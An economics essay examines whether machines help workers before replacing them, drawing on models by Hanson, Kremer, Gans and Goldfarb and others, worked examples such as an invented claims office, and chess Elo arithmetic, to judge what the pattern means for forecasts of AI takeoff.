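# Whether Machines Help Workers Before Replacing Them, and What That Means for AI Takeoff

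## The question and the terms it needs

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. In a familiar account of its history, a new machine first makes workers more productive and replaces them only later, once it has improved. Many people who forecast the effects of AI assume that it will follow the same order, and some cite past automation as evidence.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a clear version of the account in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, using farming as the example. Better plows sped up parts of the job, then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole parts of it. Eventually combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, and farm employment fell steeply. Amodei says he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI going the same way. He mainly doubts that displaced workers will move to new jobs, as farm workers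 moved to factories, because he expects AI to advance faster than earlier machines and to be good at the new jobs too.

Other writers describe the same order in terms of pay or performance. *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), a career guide from 80,000 Hours, predicts that average wages will rise before they fall. *Cyborg periods*, an essay by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages of performance in a given field: people are better than AI at first, then teams of people and AI are better than either alone, then AI is better and people contribute little or even get in the way. Jobs, wages and performance can move in different directions, so evidence for one version of the claim may not support another.

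### Why forecasters care about the order

If AI has to help workers before it can replace them, they and their governments will have some warning. A government could see AI making accountants faster, conclude that it will soon do the accounts alone, and have some years to prepare. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy finds similar reassurance in research suggesting that AI improves gradually across many tasks, like a rising tide, which would give governments, workers and firms time to adapt.

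If machines help workers before replacing them, there also seems to be a period when people can still control what happens. Kulveit and Hadshar expect the key decisions about deploying AI to be made while people and AI work together. They expect the most important work on preventing catastrophe to happen then too, because people will have AI's help and a better idea of what very advanced systems look like. Afterwards, they write, "it may be too late to change trajectories". They also think the period could be short enough to feel like a crisis.

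How short depends on *takeoff*, the passage from AI that does a modest share of valuable work to AI that does nearly all of it and exceeds people. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff as the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could do the necessary engineering and reorganisation within a year. Davidson's median guess was three years, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of about four months to twenty years. Newer models use other milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has one for the full automation of coding and another for superintelligence. A takeoff measured from the first of these begins only after programmers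 are no longer needed to write code.

Gradual progress can still be fast. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff in under a year at about 15 percent, even if AI improved without any sudden jump. He also distinguished what AI can do from what people have it do. He guessed that if AI does what its developers intend, its use would take around ten years to spread from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, much longer than the underlying ability would take to grow. Many people would keep their jobs during that lag. Some would still be improving the result, while others would be there only because their employer had not yet reorganised.

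### The terms

A *task* is one unit of work within a job, such as counting out cash or reading a scan. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that how finely to divide a job into tasks is a matter of choice. *Augmentation* means that a technology makes people more productive at work they still do. The paper's example is an electrician who swaps a hand wire stripper for an electric one and finishes the installation sooner. *Substitution* means that a technology does work that people did, so the work requires less human labour. For electricians, an example would be a robot that installs the cable.

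A *complement* to human labour is something that raises demand for that labour when it improves or gets cheaper. A technology can augment labour without being a complement to it. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, gives the example of fertilizer, which raises a farm's output without taking over anyone's task. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the farms end up needing fewer workers. Tadepalli argues more generally that the distinction between automation and augmentation predicts what happens to workers only if everything else in the economy stays fixed.

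Researchers also draw the line between automation and augmentation in different places. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) codes a technology as having an augmentation path only if it reduces the human labour in a substantial part of the task, so a tool that improved the quality of the work but saved no time would not qualify. It also separates what is feasible from what is likely in a given country around 2026, which is sensible because a technology that could credibly replace workers may not have done so yet. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) treats the difference as one of degree, using a five-level scale of human agency on which the two lowest levels favour automation and the other three favour augmentation.

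That scale helps define *agent*, which here means an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. An assistant drafts the paragraph someone asked for, while an agent takes the assignment, gathers the material, writes the document and sends it. Many products fall between the two, and the same product can be either, depending on how much its user delegates.

The *assisting phase* is the period in which a person with a machine outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. It corresponds to the middle stage in Kulveit and Hadshar's scheme. *Parity* is the point at which a machine alone does a task as well as a skilled person, at similar cost. The assisting phase can continue after parity, because two equally good performers who make different mistakes may still do better together. It ends when the person no longer adds anything. People often stay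 in the job past that point, for legal reasons or out of habit, so payroll data alone would not show whether the phase had ended.

Some of those who stay will have an *oversight role*, a job of checking, approving, correcting or stopping work that a machine does. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, expects that employers who adopt AI agents will at first keep teams of people to set direction, give feedback and verify outputs. He also gives an example in which one employee oversees four checkout kiosks that replaced four cashiers, so output per worker has risen but three of the four jobs are gone.

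### Ten clerks and a machine

The checkout example has fewer workers at the end than at the start. An invented office shows how the same kind of machine can produce the opposite result. Ten clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a month, and each claim consists of ten tasks of equal length. A machine takes over six of the ten tasks. Each claim now needs 40 percent of the human work it needed before. Processing becomes cheaper, customers bring more business, and the office ends up handling 3,000 claims a month. The number of clerks it needs is the old headcount, times the growth in output, times the share of the work left to people:

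10 × 3 × 0.4 = 12

The machine substituted for 60 percent of the clerks' tasks, and the number of clerks grew by a fifth. If output had only doubled, the office would have needed eight clerks, so the result depends on demand as much as on the machine.

| What one counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly tasks clerks do, among the six the machine took | 6,000 | 0 |
| Monthly tasks clerks do, among the other four | 4,000 | 12,000 |
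| Share of all tasks that people do | 100% | 40% |
| Claims per clerk per month | 100 | 250 |
| Clerks in the office | 10 | 12 |

Someone could correctly cite the top row as evidence that the machine replaced people, or the bottom row as evidence that it helped them.

The headcount also doesn't show who the twelve are. Perhaps one clerk, who was valued only for the six lost tasks, left and three newcomers arrived. Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal write in *Automation versus augmentation* that "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." Digital maps took away the advantage of London taxi drivers who had spent years memorising the streets, but they also let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. The measured effect on drivers therefore depends on whether we count only the traditional taxi drivers or everyone who drives passengers.

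The result can reverse again when we count jobs across the industry instead of in one office. Suppose the extra 2,000 claims came from two rival offices of the same size, which then closed. The surviving office still grew from ten clerks to twelve, but the industry shrank from thirty to twelve.

The table does not show what happens to pay. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by three effects, which can move in different directions. Automation raises output per hour, but it lowers the value of the expertise it makes obsolete and the share of income that goes to labour. A tool that augments labour also raises output per hour, but it leaves labour's share roughly unchanged and may raise or lower the value of expertise. The clerks' pay depends heavily on which four tasks remain. The twelve may earn more than the ten did if those tasks are the difficult ones, but if anyone could learn them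 in an afternoon, the office has no reason to keep paying a clerk's wage.

Data on AI use are just as sensitive to the choice of measure. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) covers use of Anthropic's Claude models on the Claude.ai chat site and through the programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. On the interface, 77 percent of transcripts fit automation patterns and 12 percent fit augmentation, while the split on the chat site was nearly even. Counting by task instead of by transcript widens the gap between the two, with automation dominant in 97 percent of tasks on the interface and 47 percent on the chat site. These figures measure how people use one company's models, not whether any occupation grew or shrank.

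### Four possible sequences

With the terms fixed, the claim under test becomes one possibility among four.

The claim describes a sequence, *help, then replacement*. At first, a worker and a machine together do better than either alone. The machine keeps improving until the worker no longer adds anything, and the occupation shrinks.

In *immediate replacement*, the machine is good enough, or cheap enough, to do the task alone when it arrives, so there is no middle period in which people work alongside it. Kulveit and Hadshar allow for this, and for a middle period so brief that it hardly counts.

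In *lasting help*, the machine improves for decades and the person goes on contributing. *Cyborg periods* also allows for this, since some fields might never reach the stage at which AI dominates. Early on, lasting help looks exactly like help followed by replacement, so a forecaster can tell them apart only in the later years.

The remaining possibility is *replacement of tasks with job growth that later reverses*. Suppose the clerks' office gets a second machine, which takes over three of the clerks' four remaining tasks. Each claim now needs a tenth of the original human work, so the office needs only three clerks to process 3,000 claims a month. To keep even the original ten, it would have to process 10,000. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei described the hopeful side of this arithmetic, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people all move to the other 10 percent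 and become ten times as productive. That preserves their jobs only if customers want ten times as much. At 99 percent automation, customers would have to want a hundred times as much, and at 100 percent no amount of demand would preserve the jobs. 80,000 Hours describes a similar pattern for American bank tellers, whose jobs grew for two decades after cash machines spread and later declined.

On a graph of employment, this reversal can look the same as help followed by replacement, with a rise and then a fall, but the causes differ. In the clerks' office, the machine replaced people in six tasks from its first day, and employment grew because of customer demand. A forecaster who took the rising headcount as proof that the machine needed people would have been reassured when there was most reason to pay attention.

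### What "reliably" would require

The claim that machines *reliably* help workers before replacing them is about frequency, so it needs a denominator. The denominator could be all the cases in which machines ended up replacing people, and the question is then how many of those began with a period of help. It could also be all the cases in which machines helped people, and the question is then how many of those ended in replacement. Help is a good warning of replacement only if both shares are high. If every replacement began with a period of help, but only one helpful machine in ten went on to replace anyone, help would be a very poor warning.

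The count has to include machines that aren't famous. Suppose a hundred machines have entered workplaces, twenty of them are famous, and eighteen of those twenty helped workers before replacing them. That is 90 percent of the famous machines, but if nobody has examined the other eighty, the share of all hundred could be anywhere from 18 to 98 percent. The famous twenty are unlikely to be a fair sample, because people tell stories about machines that helped for years and then abruptly replaced workers. A machine that took over an obscure job within a year leaves little trace, and people don't think to count one that has been useful for a century without replacing anyone. Machines that are still assisting people can't yet be counted for or against the pattern.

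The person counting also has to choose the unit before looking at the outcomes, because someone free to switch between tasks, offices and industries could fit the clerks to almost any of the four sequences. They also have to set a minimum length for the assisting phase. Otherwise a machine that helped for a month would qualify, and a month is too short to help a government plan for unemployment. Even a high frequency would apply to AI only to the extent that AI resembles the machines counted, and the speed and breadth Amodei expects of AI are reasons to think the resemblance is limited.

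## The view that assistance is a stage before replacement

Some computer scientists expected machines to help people think, and later to think without them, before computers could do much of either. J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, based his case partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957, though he was the only subject and said he hoped he wasn't typical. He found that about 85 percent of what he had regarded as thinking time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. One comparison of six experiments took several hours of calculation, after which he needed only seconds to see the answer. He argued that a computer could do the preparation while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, judged the results and dealt with rare situations that no programmer had foreseen.

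Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, but he was much less sure how long it would last. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

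Even in 1960, assistance did not always come before replacement. Licklider described large control systems whose designers had tried to automate everything and fallen short. The remaining operators mainly did what had proved infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". These systems had already replaced workers, although the partnership between people and computers that Licklider wanted did not yet exist.

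### Why wages could rise first and fall later

Licklider did not explain why machines that raise the value of human work should later lower it. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) offers an economic model of how this could happen. In its simplest version, ordinary computers make workers more productive, while machine workers do the workers' own jobs. Both need the same computer hardware, which keeps getting cheaper.

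While hardware is expensive, a machine worker costs more than a person's wage, so nobody builds one. Firms buy ordinary computers instead, and they buy more as the price falls. This raises output per person, and wages rise in proportion, while the cost of a machine worker keeps falling. Once that cost meets the wage, investors start building machine workers. Wages can't stay above the machine's cost after that, because investors could profit by building more machines. Wages then fall in step with hardware prices, halving every two years if those prices do.

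Total output, by contrast, grows much faster. With parameters that Hanson calls conservative, the world economy grows 4.3 percent a year before machine workers arrive and 45 percent a year afterwards, so it doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who own a steady share of the capital get rich, while those who live on wages may earn too little to survive.

The switch in this version is abrupt, so Hanson built another in which automation creeps forward. He lined up all the jobs in the economy by how large an advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs below a certain border and people do those above it, and the border moves up as computers get cheaper. Doing any one job better makes all the others more valuable, so a computer that takes over bookkeeping raises the value of the work that salespeople do. The wage then depends on two things:

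wage = constant × output per person × share of jobs left to people

The last term hardly matters early on. If computers go from doing 10 percent of jobs to 20 percent, the human share falls from 90 to 80 percent, and output per person has to rise by only 12.5 percent to keep wages level. If they go from 80 to 90 percent, the human share halves, and output per person has to double. The same increase in automation is therefore much harder to absorb near the end than at the start.

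Hanson also gives an example of how fast computers could take over the middle half of job types. In it, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows 22 percent a year. Computers then go from a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Output per person a little more than doubles while the human share of jobs falls to a third of its starting level, which leaves wages about a quarter lower. The speed depends more on computer prices than on the high growth rate. With growth in output per person of 2.8 percent, the rate in his example before machine intelligence, the same equations give just under six years and a much deeper fall in wages.

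Wages are not certain to fall even in Hanson's model. If customers insist on human workers for some services, perhaps for status, and those services keep a constant share of income, wages keep rising with the economy. Wages can also keep rising if people's advantage over machines grows steeply enough in the last jobs on the line. Hanson did not model new kinds of jobs, which many economists would consider first.

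A bigger limitation for forecasting a particular occupation is that nobody in this model works alongside a machine at the same job. A bookkeeper's wages rise for years because computers are doing other jobs, and then computers take over bookkeeping too. The model supports the claim that help comes before replacement for average wages across the economy, but it gives no reason to expect machines to assist workers with any given task before taking it over.

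### Three periods and a thousand dollars

*Cyborg periods*, a 2023 essay by Kulveit and Hadshar, describes three stages of performance in particular fields. People do best in the human period, teams of people and AI do best in the cyborg period, and people add little or nothing in the AI period. At the time, Kulveit and Hadshar put high-level organisational decisions in the human period; programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period; and chess, go and shogi in the AI period. They thought global supply chains had been in the cyborg period for decades.

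Each field has its own transitions, so there is no single date when AI stops assisting workers and starts replacing them. Although the essay's table might suggest a fixed order, the essay allows for fields that pass through the cyborg period very quickly, skip it or never leave it.

In a comment under the essay, Kulveit proposed identifying which period a field is in by considering how best to split a project's $1,000 budget between people and AI. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, some should go to each, even if either one's price changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and spending even one dollar on a person would make the result worse.

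One advantage of the test is that researchers can partly measure it. Kulveit suggested tracking what share of costs goes to AI in quantitative trading, coding and advertising. The test also accounts for cost, which a contest between a person and a machine leaves out. He admitted that the definition was loose. Artists and philosophers already used some AI at the edges of their work, so applying the definition means drawing an artificial line around the core of a project. He was also unsure how to count people who tell a well-aligned AI what they want. Their feedback stays valuable however good the AI becomes, and if it counts as a contribution to the work, the cyborg period may never end for work done for people.

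### Can adding a person make the result worse?

Another commenter doubted that chess had already reached the AI period. The commenter argued that a person paired with a chess engine can't be weaker than the engine, because the person can always play the move it suggests. More generally, a team can ignore any member who has nothing to offer, so adding such a member should never make the team weaker.

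That is true of a team that knows when to ignore its members, but Kulveit replied that people often don't know. Suppose a person would do better than the machine in one decision out of 1,000 but can't tell which one. If they overrule the machine twenty times, including that once, they improve one decision and may spoil nineteen. If they never overrule it, they do no damage but contribute nothing, and their pay still comes out of the $1,000. Kulveit guessed that in chess, spending money on more computing power would already improve play more than spending it on the human partner. The evidence on teams bears on whether people still add anything in the slowest forms of chess.

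Moreover, if a person can always copy the machine, the objection shows only that the team is never worse than the machine alone. The assisting phase requires the team to be *better*, so it has already ended for a person who only copies.

### Steady progress, sudden equivalence

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in the essay *Horses* (2025) that if the phase does end, people might get very little notice, even if the machines improve at a constant pace. Engines got better for generations before horse numbers collapsed. Hanson, citing the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, had already compared workers to horses, which carriages made more useful before cars replaced them.

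Jones's other example is chess, where one can check the arithmetic. By his account, computers gained about 50 rating points a year, and within ten years a grandmaster went from winning 90 percent of games against them to losing 90 percent. Chess uses the Elo system, in which the gap *d* between two players' ratings predicts the score of the higher-rated one, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

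For a lower-rated player, *d* is negative. At 50 points a year, a person's expected score changes like this:

| Years before or after the machine draws level | Person's lead in points | Person's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before | 750 | 99% |
| 10 before | 500 | 95% |
| 5 before | 250 | 81% |
| Level | 0 | 50% |
| 5 after | −250 | 19% |
| 10 after | −500 | 5% |
| 15 after | −750 | 1% |

At Jones's rate, ten years of progress would lower the grandmaster's expected score from 81 percent to 19 percent, a smaller drop than Jones's 90 to 10. A drop from 90 to 10 requires computers to gain about 760 points, which would take 15 years at that rate. To do it in ten, they would have had to gain about 76 points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best machine a rating of 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020, a gain of only about 47 points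 a year. Draws make the required gain slightly larger, since a player who wins 90 percent of games and draws a few others scores more than 90 percent.

His pace is too fast by about half, but he is right about the shape of the decline. The person's score drops by only 4 percentage points between 15 and 10 years before the machine matches the person, then by 31 points in the last five years. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no change for a long time, even though the ratings were moving steadily.

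The curve is for one person, however, and a workforce has many. AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating of 800, in 1957, to above the best human player, in 2006, though it says the early figure is shaky. If ratings rose in a straight line between those dates, computers matched an average player, rated 1500, in about 1973 and a typical professional, rated 2200, in about 1990. Kasparov could have had decades of warning by watching computers overtake weaker players. An occupation would get similar warning if skill varied as widely among its members, but not if they all performed at about the same level.

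Jones's curve also compares a person with a machine, so it can't show whether the two together would outperform either alone. It gives the date when the machine matches the person, but the assisting phase may end later.

### The centaur phase in software

Amodei compares software engineering to chess. In podcast remarks from early 2026, reported by Business Insider and summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that engineers and AI currently do better together than either does alone, but that this phase might be "very brief". He said that 15 to 20 years ago, a person who checked a chess machine's moves could beat both an unaided person and an unaided machine, but that machines have since surpassed such pairs.

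Those dates put the centaurs in about 2006 to 2011. AI Impacts estimates that the best machine had overtaken the best human by the start of that period, so the phase Amodei remembers came around and after parity, not during the long period when machines were catching up. If software follows chess, engineers could still be useful for some years after AI has become the better programmer. Amodei's "low single-digit numbers of years" referred to disruption to entry-level white-collar work, and he gave no figure for the centaur phase itself. Chess would be weak evidence for such a figure anyway, and Kulveit expected transitions in more complex fields to be less sharp.

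His company's history does show the tools changing quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building its models into stages. Until 2023 people wrote the code. From 2023 they copied short snippets from chatbots, from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents, though engineers were still part of the process. In the last stage, which the company dates "20XX" and does not consider inevitable, AI builds its own successor. In February 2026, Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* found the excitement about agents largely confined to software engineering, so other occupations may have been at an earlier stage.

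### Workers who train their replacement

Machines that overtake people at chess or programming might stall before they reach the rest of the economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models when that would happen. In the model, doing a task produces data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work. The data never wears out, and it makes machines more productive at that task, with diminishing returns. For each task, producers use a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

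If data from one task is useless for every other task, how far automation goes depends on two numbers. The first, σ, measures how readily the economy shifts towards tasks that have become cheap. The second, η, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much machines' productivity rises with more data. If η is 0.2, for example, doubling the data makes a machine about 15 percent more productive.

If σ is at most 1/η (5 in this example), machines eventually do everything, and wages rise at first and then level off. If σ is greater than 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how much machines gain from data on them, automation stops partway and wages grow without limit.

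In this account, workers are less safe in the long run when the economy can't do without their tasks. If other tasks can't easily stand in for theirs, people keep doing much of the work that machines can't yet do cheaply, which produces the data the machines lack. Farboodi and colleagues describe this as labour training its own replacement. When tasks are easy to swap, production concentrates on the few that machines already do well, so data accumulates there and people keep the remaining tasks.

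That refuge disappears if data from each task helps machines with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks. Machines then eventually do everything, whatever the values of σ and η. This version of the view therefore depends heavily on how well AI systems transfer skills from one kind of work to another. The proof also assumes that machines improve without limit as data accumulates. A task at which their performance is limited could stay with people. As in Hanson's model, either a person or a machine does each task, so the help workers get comes from the automation of other tasks.

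Full automation can still take a very long time. Without spillovers and with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1−η). If η is 0.2, that power is −1/4, so each halving of the human share takes fifteen times as long as all the time before it. An economy that took ten years to reduce the human share to a tenth would need roughly another 150 to reduce it to a twentieth. When Farboodi and colleagues also let the stock of machines grow, output explodes within a finite time, but long-run wages still stagnate.

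## The view that people remain complementary to machines

In the models of Hanson and of Farboodi and colleagues, people gain from machines as long as the machines leave them something valuable to do. Many economists expect that to continue indefinitely. This could mean that people will keep some kind of paid work, or that they will stay in the particular work AI enters. The assisting phase can last only if people stay in that work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software and becomes a carer still has paid work, but software is no longer helping her do bookkeeping.

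When people remain in an occupation alongside machines, their wages and employment can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that as computers spread through offices, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell while their employment rose. Autor and Thompson argue that computers left accounting clerks with harder work and inventory clerks with easier work, which more people could do.

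### The tasks that machines leave

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives the basic argument for lasting complementarity. Most work combines inputs that can't replace one another, such as strength, judgment and technical skill. If a machine makes one of them cheaper or better, the others usually become more valuable. For example, an excavator digs foundations quickly, so a bricklayer can work on more houses in a year, even though bricklaying itself hasn't changed.

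Autor sets three conditions for workers to gain from automation. First, they have to supply the tasks that become more valuable, so a labourer who can only use a shovel doesn't benefit. Second, those tasks have to be hard for newcomers to take up, or competition will hold down pay. He cites American estate agents, whose numbers grew so much when house prices rose that their average earnings didn't rise. Third, customers have to want more of the product, or of something else that people make.

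Workers' advantage may also be temporary, because machines may be able to do a task in one decade that they couldn't do in the last. Autor's example is the Amazon warehouse, where robots carried shelves to human pickers, who took out the goods and packed them. He wrote that no robot could yet do the picking at a reasonable cost. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, now lists picking and packing among the jobs that should worry people most, and describes warehouses abroad that run around the clock with very few workers. Autor's argument explains why the pickers were valuable in 2015, but it can't be used to predict how long that would last.

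### New work

Even if machines eventually take every task that exists today, people may find new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe two opposing effects. The *displacement effect* lowers labour's share of income when machines take over tasks that people did. The *reinstatement effect* raises labour's share and the demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the invented claims office, the machine that took six of the clerks' ten tasks displaced labour. If the office then had clerks advise customers on preventing fraud, that new task would reinstate some of it.

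Displacement and reinstatement need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects from American industry data. They attributed the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

In a 2024 study called *New Frontiers*, Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller tried to count new work directly. They used the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the bureau uses to sort people's answers into occupations. By comparing successive editions, they identified the titles that were new in each decade, such as wind turbine technician. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that had not existed in 1940. Some of these may be old jobs that were renamed or divided more finely, but the share would still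 be large if many of them were excluded.

The study is strong evidence that people kept paid work, but much weaker evidence that they stayed in the kinds of work that machines entered. It found that new work appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs until 1980, and after that mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser degree, low-paid services. A typist displaced in 1985 did not necessarily get one of the new professional jobs. The study also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while the boost from augmentation had not grown to match.

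A new task reinstates labour only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. People nearly always did when each machine had a narrow purpose, but Amodei does not expect AI to be so narrow. Horses eventually lost this advantage over machines. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* finds that the number of horses per person held steady or rose in the 600 years before 1900, while the English and later the American economy changed completely. New tasks kept appearing for horses until engines arrived that could do nearly all of those tasks.

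### When one bad step ruins the product

The next argument is named after the O-ring, a cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer modelled production as a series of steps in which one failure makes the whole product worthless, so the reliability of each step multiplies that of the others.

Suppose making a product takes ten steps, each step works 90 percent of the time, and the product is sound only if every step works. Only 35 percent of the products are sound. A more careful worker who raises one step to 99 percent adds about 3.5 percentage points. If machines raise the other nine steps to 99 percent, the same improvement by the worker adds 8.2 points, so better machines have more than doubled the value of her care.

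*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest. In its model, which Imas sets out step by step, output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task the worker does is proportional to the hours she spends on it. If a job has four tasks and each hour on a task adds one unit of quality, a worker who divides an eight-hour day equally among them produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over three of the tasks at the same quality, she can spend all eight hours on the fourth, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64.

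The machine can raise output even if it does the task worse than she did. If it takes over only one task, output rises as long as its quality is above 0.84, less than half of hers, because the gain from her concentrating on the other three tasks outweighs the loss.

The same arithmetic shows how the arrangement could end. In the table, the machine improves while the worker spends all eight hours on one task. The table compares the result with having the machine do all four tasks.

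| Quality of the machine's work | Output with the worker on one task | Output of the machine alone | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

If the price of the product stays the same, the worker becomes nine times as valuable as the machine improves from 2 to 6, but her value falls to zero by the time it reaches 8. The O-ring argument is therefore a good reason to expect machines to help workers while people are still better at something, but it gives no reason to think people always will be better at something.

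The numbers also overstate what the worker can do, since few people do a task four times as well when given four times as long. And a firm may let her go before her contribution reaches zero. Albrecht (2026), who is generally optimistic about human work, notes in *You are not a horse* that producing only slightly more with a person and an AI than with the AI alone doesn't justify the person's wage.

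Imas gives another reason why the end could be abrupt. Suppose it costs a firm $10 million to automate a task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if the job has nineteen other tasks that still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if this is the last task left. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, are therefore more exposed than they look, and a management consultant is safer than a list of automatable tasks suggests. A reader commenting on the essay argued that as a consultant's tasks are automated one by one, the job also comes to have few tasks, and the consultant becomes more valuable "until suddenly, you're not." Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly.

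Evidence from inside firms so far fits the hopeful part of the argument fairly well. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI strongly replaced labour in individual tasks but had only modest effects on total employment. Workers fared better when AI heavily affected only a few of their tasks, because they could move their effort to the others. But the effect on total employment was modest partly because firms that adopted AI grew, and the gains from that growth didn't necessarily go to the workers whose tasks AI had replaced.

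Firms do not always leave people the tasks they are best at. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI tends to do steps in unbroken runs, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if AI already does the one next to it, probably because passing work to a person and back takes time. A firm may therefore give AI a human step in the middle of such a run even if the person's work is valuable in the O-ring sense, because the firm saves more by removing the interruption than it loses in quality.

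### Jobs that are more than their tasks

All of these arguments treat a job as a list of tasks. Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, suspects that this picture is incomplete. In a June 2025 remark that Willison (2025) reposted, he pointed out that radiology had adopted AI enthusiastically and kept hiring, although he knew of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI. He suggested that people try to divide their own jobs into tasks such that automating each task would automate the whole job, and he expects most to say they can't. Such a division seems plausible only for other people's jobs, because outsiders don't see the details.

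This is a fair criticism of forecasts that add up automatable tasks, but it less clearly shows that machines will keep assisting workers rather than replace them. An agent might also learn the work that holds a job together, such as noticing that a request makes no sense or knowing whom to call. Task lists leave out this work, which explains why a machine can pass every test on the list and still not replace anyone for years.

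### Why a firm might stop short of full automation

The arguments so far mostly depend on what machines can't do. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that people may keep part of a task even when a machine could do all of it, because the last part costs too much to automate. AI systems improve predictably with more data, computing power and size, but each further gain in accuracy takes a much larger increase in all three. Meanwhile, the labour saved shrinks as less human work remains. A firm that wants the lowest total cost therefore stops automating when the next gain would cost more than it saves.

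A hypothetical factory pays inspectors $2 million over the time that an AI system for checking its products would last. A system with a 10 percent error rate costs $10,000, and each halving of the error rate multiplies the system's cost by ten. For simplicity, the remaining human work is proportional to the error rate.

| Error rate | Cost of the system | Remaining cost of inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
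| 10% | $10,000 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 2.5% | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |

The factory chooses the 5 percent system and keeps a twentieth of its inspectors' work. It could buy nearly full automation, but it would lose money.

In their actual model, Li and colleagues estimate the remaining human work from how much uncertainty a person must still resolve after the machine has done its part, on the grounds that people take longer to decide when more is uncertain. They applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to determine how accurately each task must be done. If each firm builds its own system, about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks is worth automating, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome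 and not merely a stage on the way to full automation.

Whether that conclusion holds in the long run depends on costs. If a hundred factories share one system, the step from 5 to 2.5 percent costs an extra $900,000 and saves them $5 million, so they take it. Li and colleagues likewise find in their data that when many firms share a system, far more tasks are worth automating, and the firms that adopt it typically leave only a small share of the task to people. Falling prices also favor more automation. In the factory example, each twentyfold fall in the cost of AI makes it worthwhile to halve the human work again. If costs fell tenfold a year, the inspectors' remaining work would halve about every 16 months. Some work would always remain for people, but automation counts as partial even when an inspector works only one hour a week.

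The factory also needs to know which 5 percent of products to send to the inspectors. If the machine gives no sign of when it is wrong, the inspectors have to check everything, and much of the saving disappears.

### Would anyone still pay for people?

Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, argues that some demand for human labour could remain even if AI replaces people in most of the work it enters. Demand would fall to zero, he says, only if no dollar that anyone spent reached a person at any point in the supply chain, including the people who designed, shipped, sold or maintained the product. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things. Demand for labour remains if some of that money goes to things that people still help to make.

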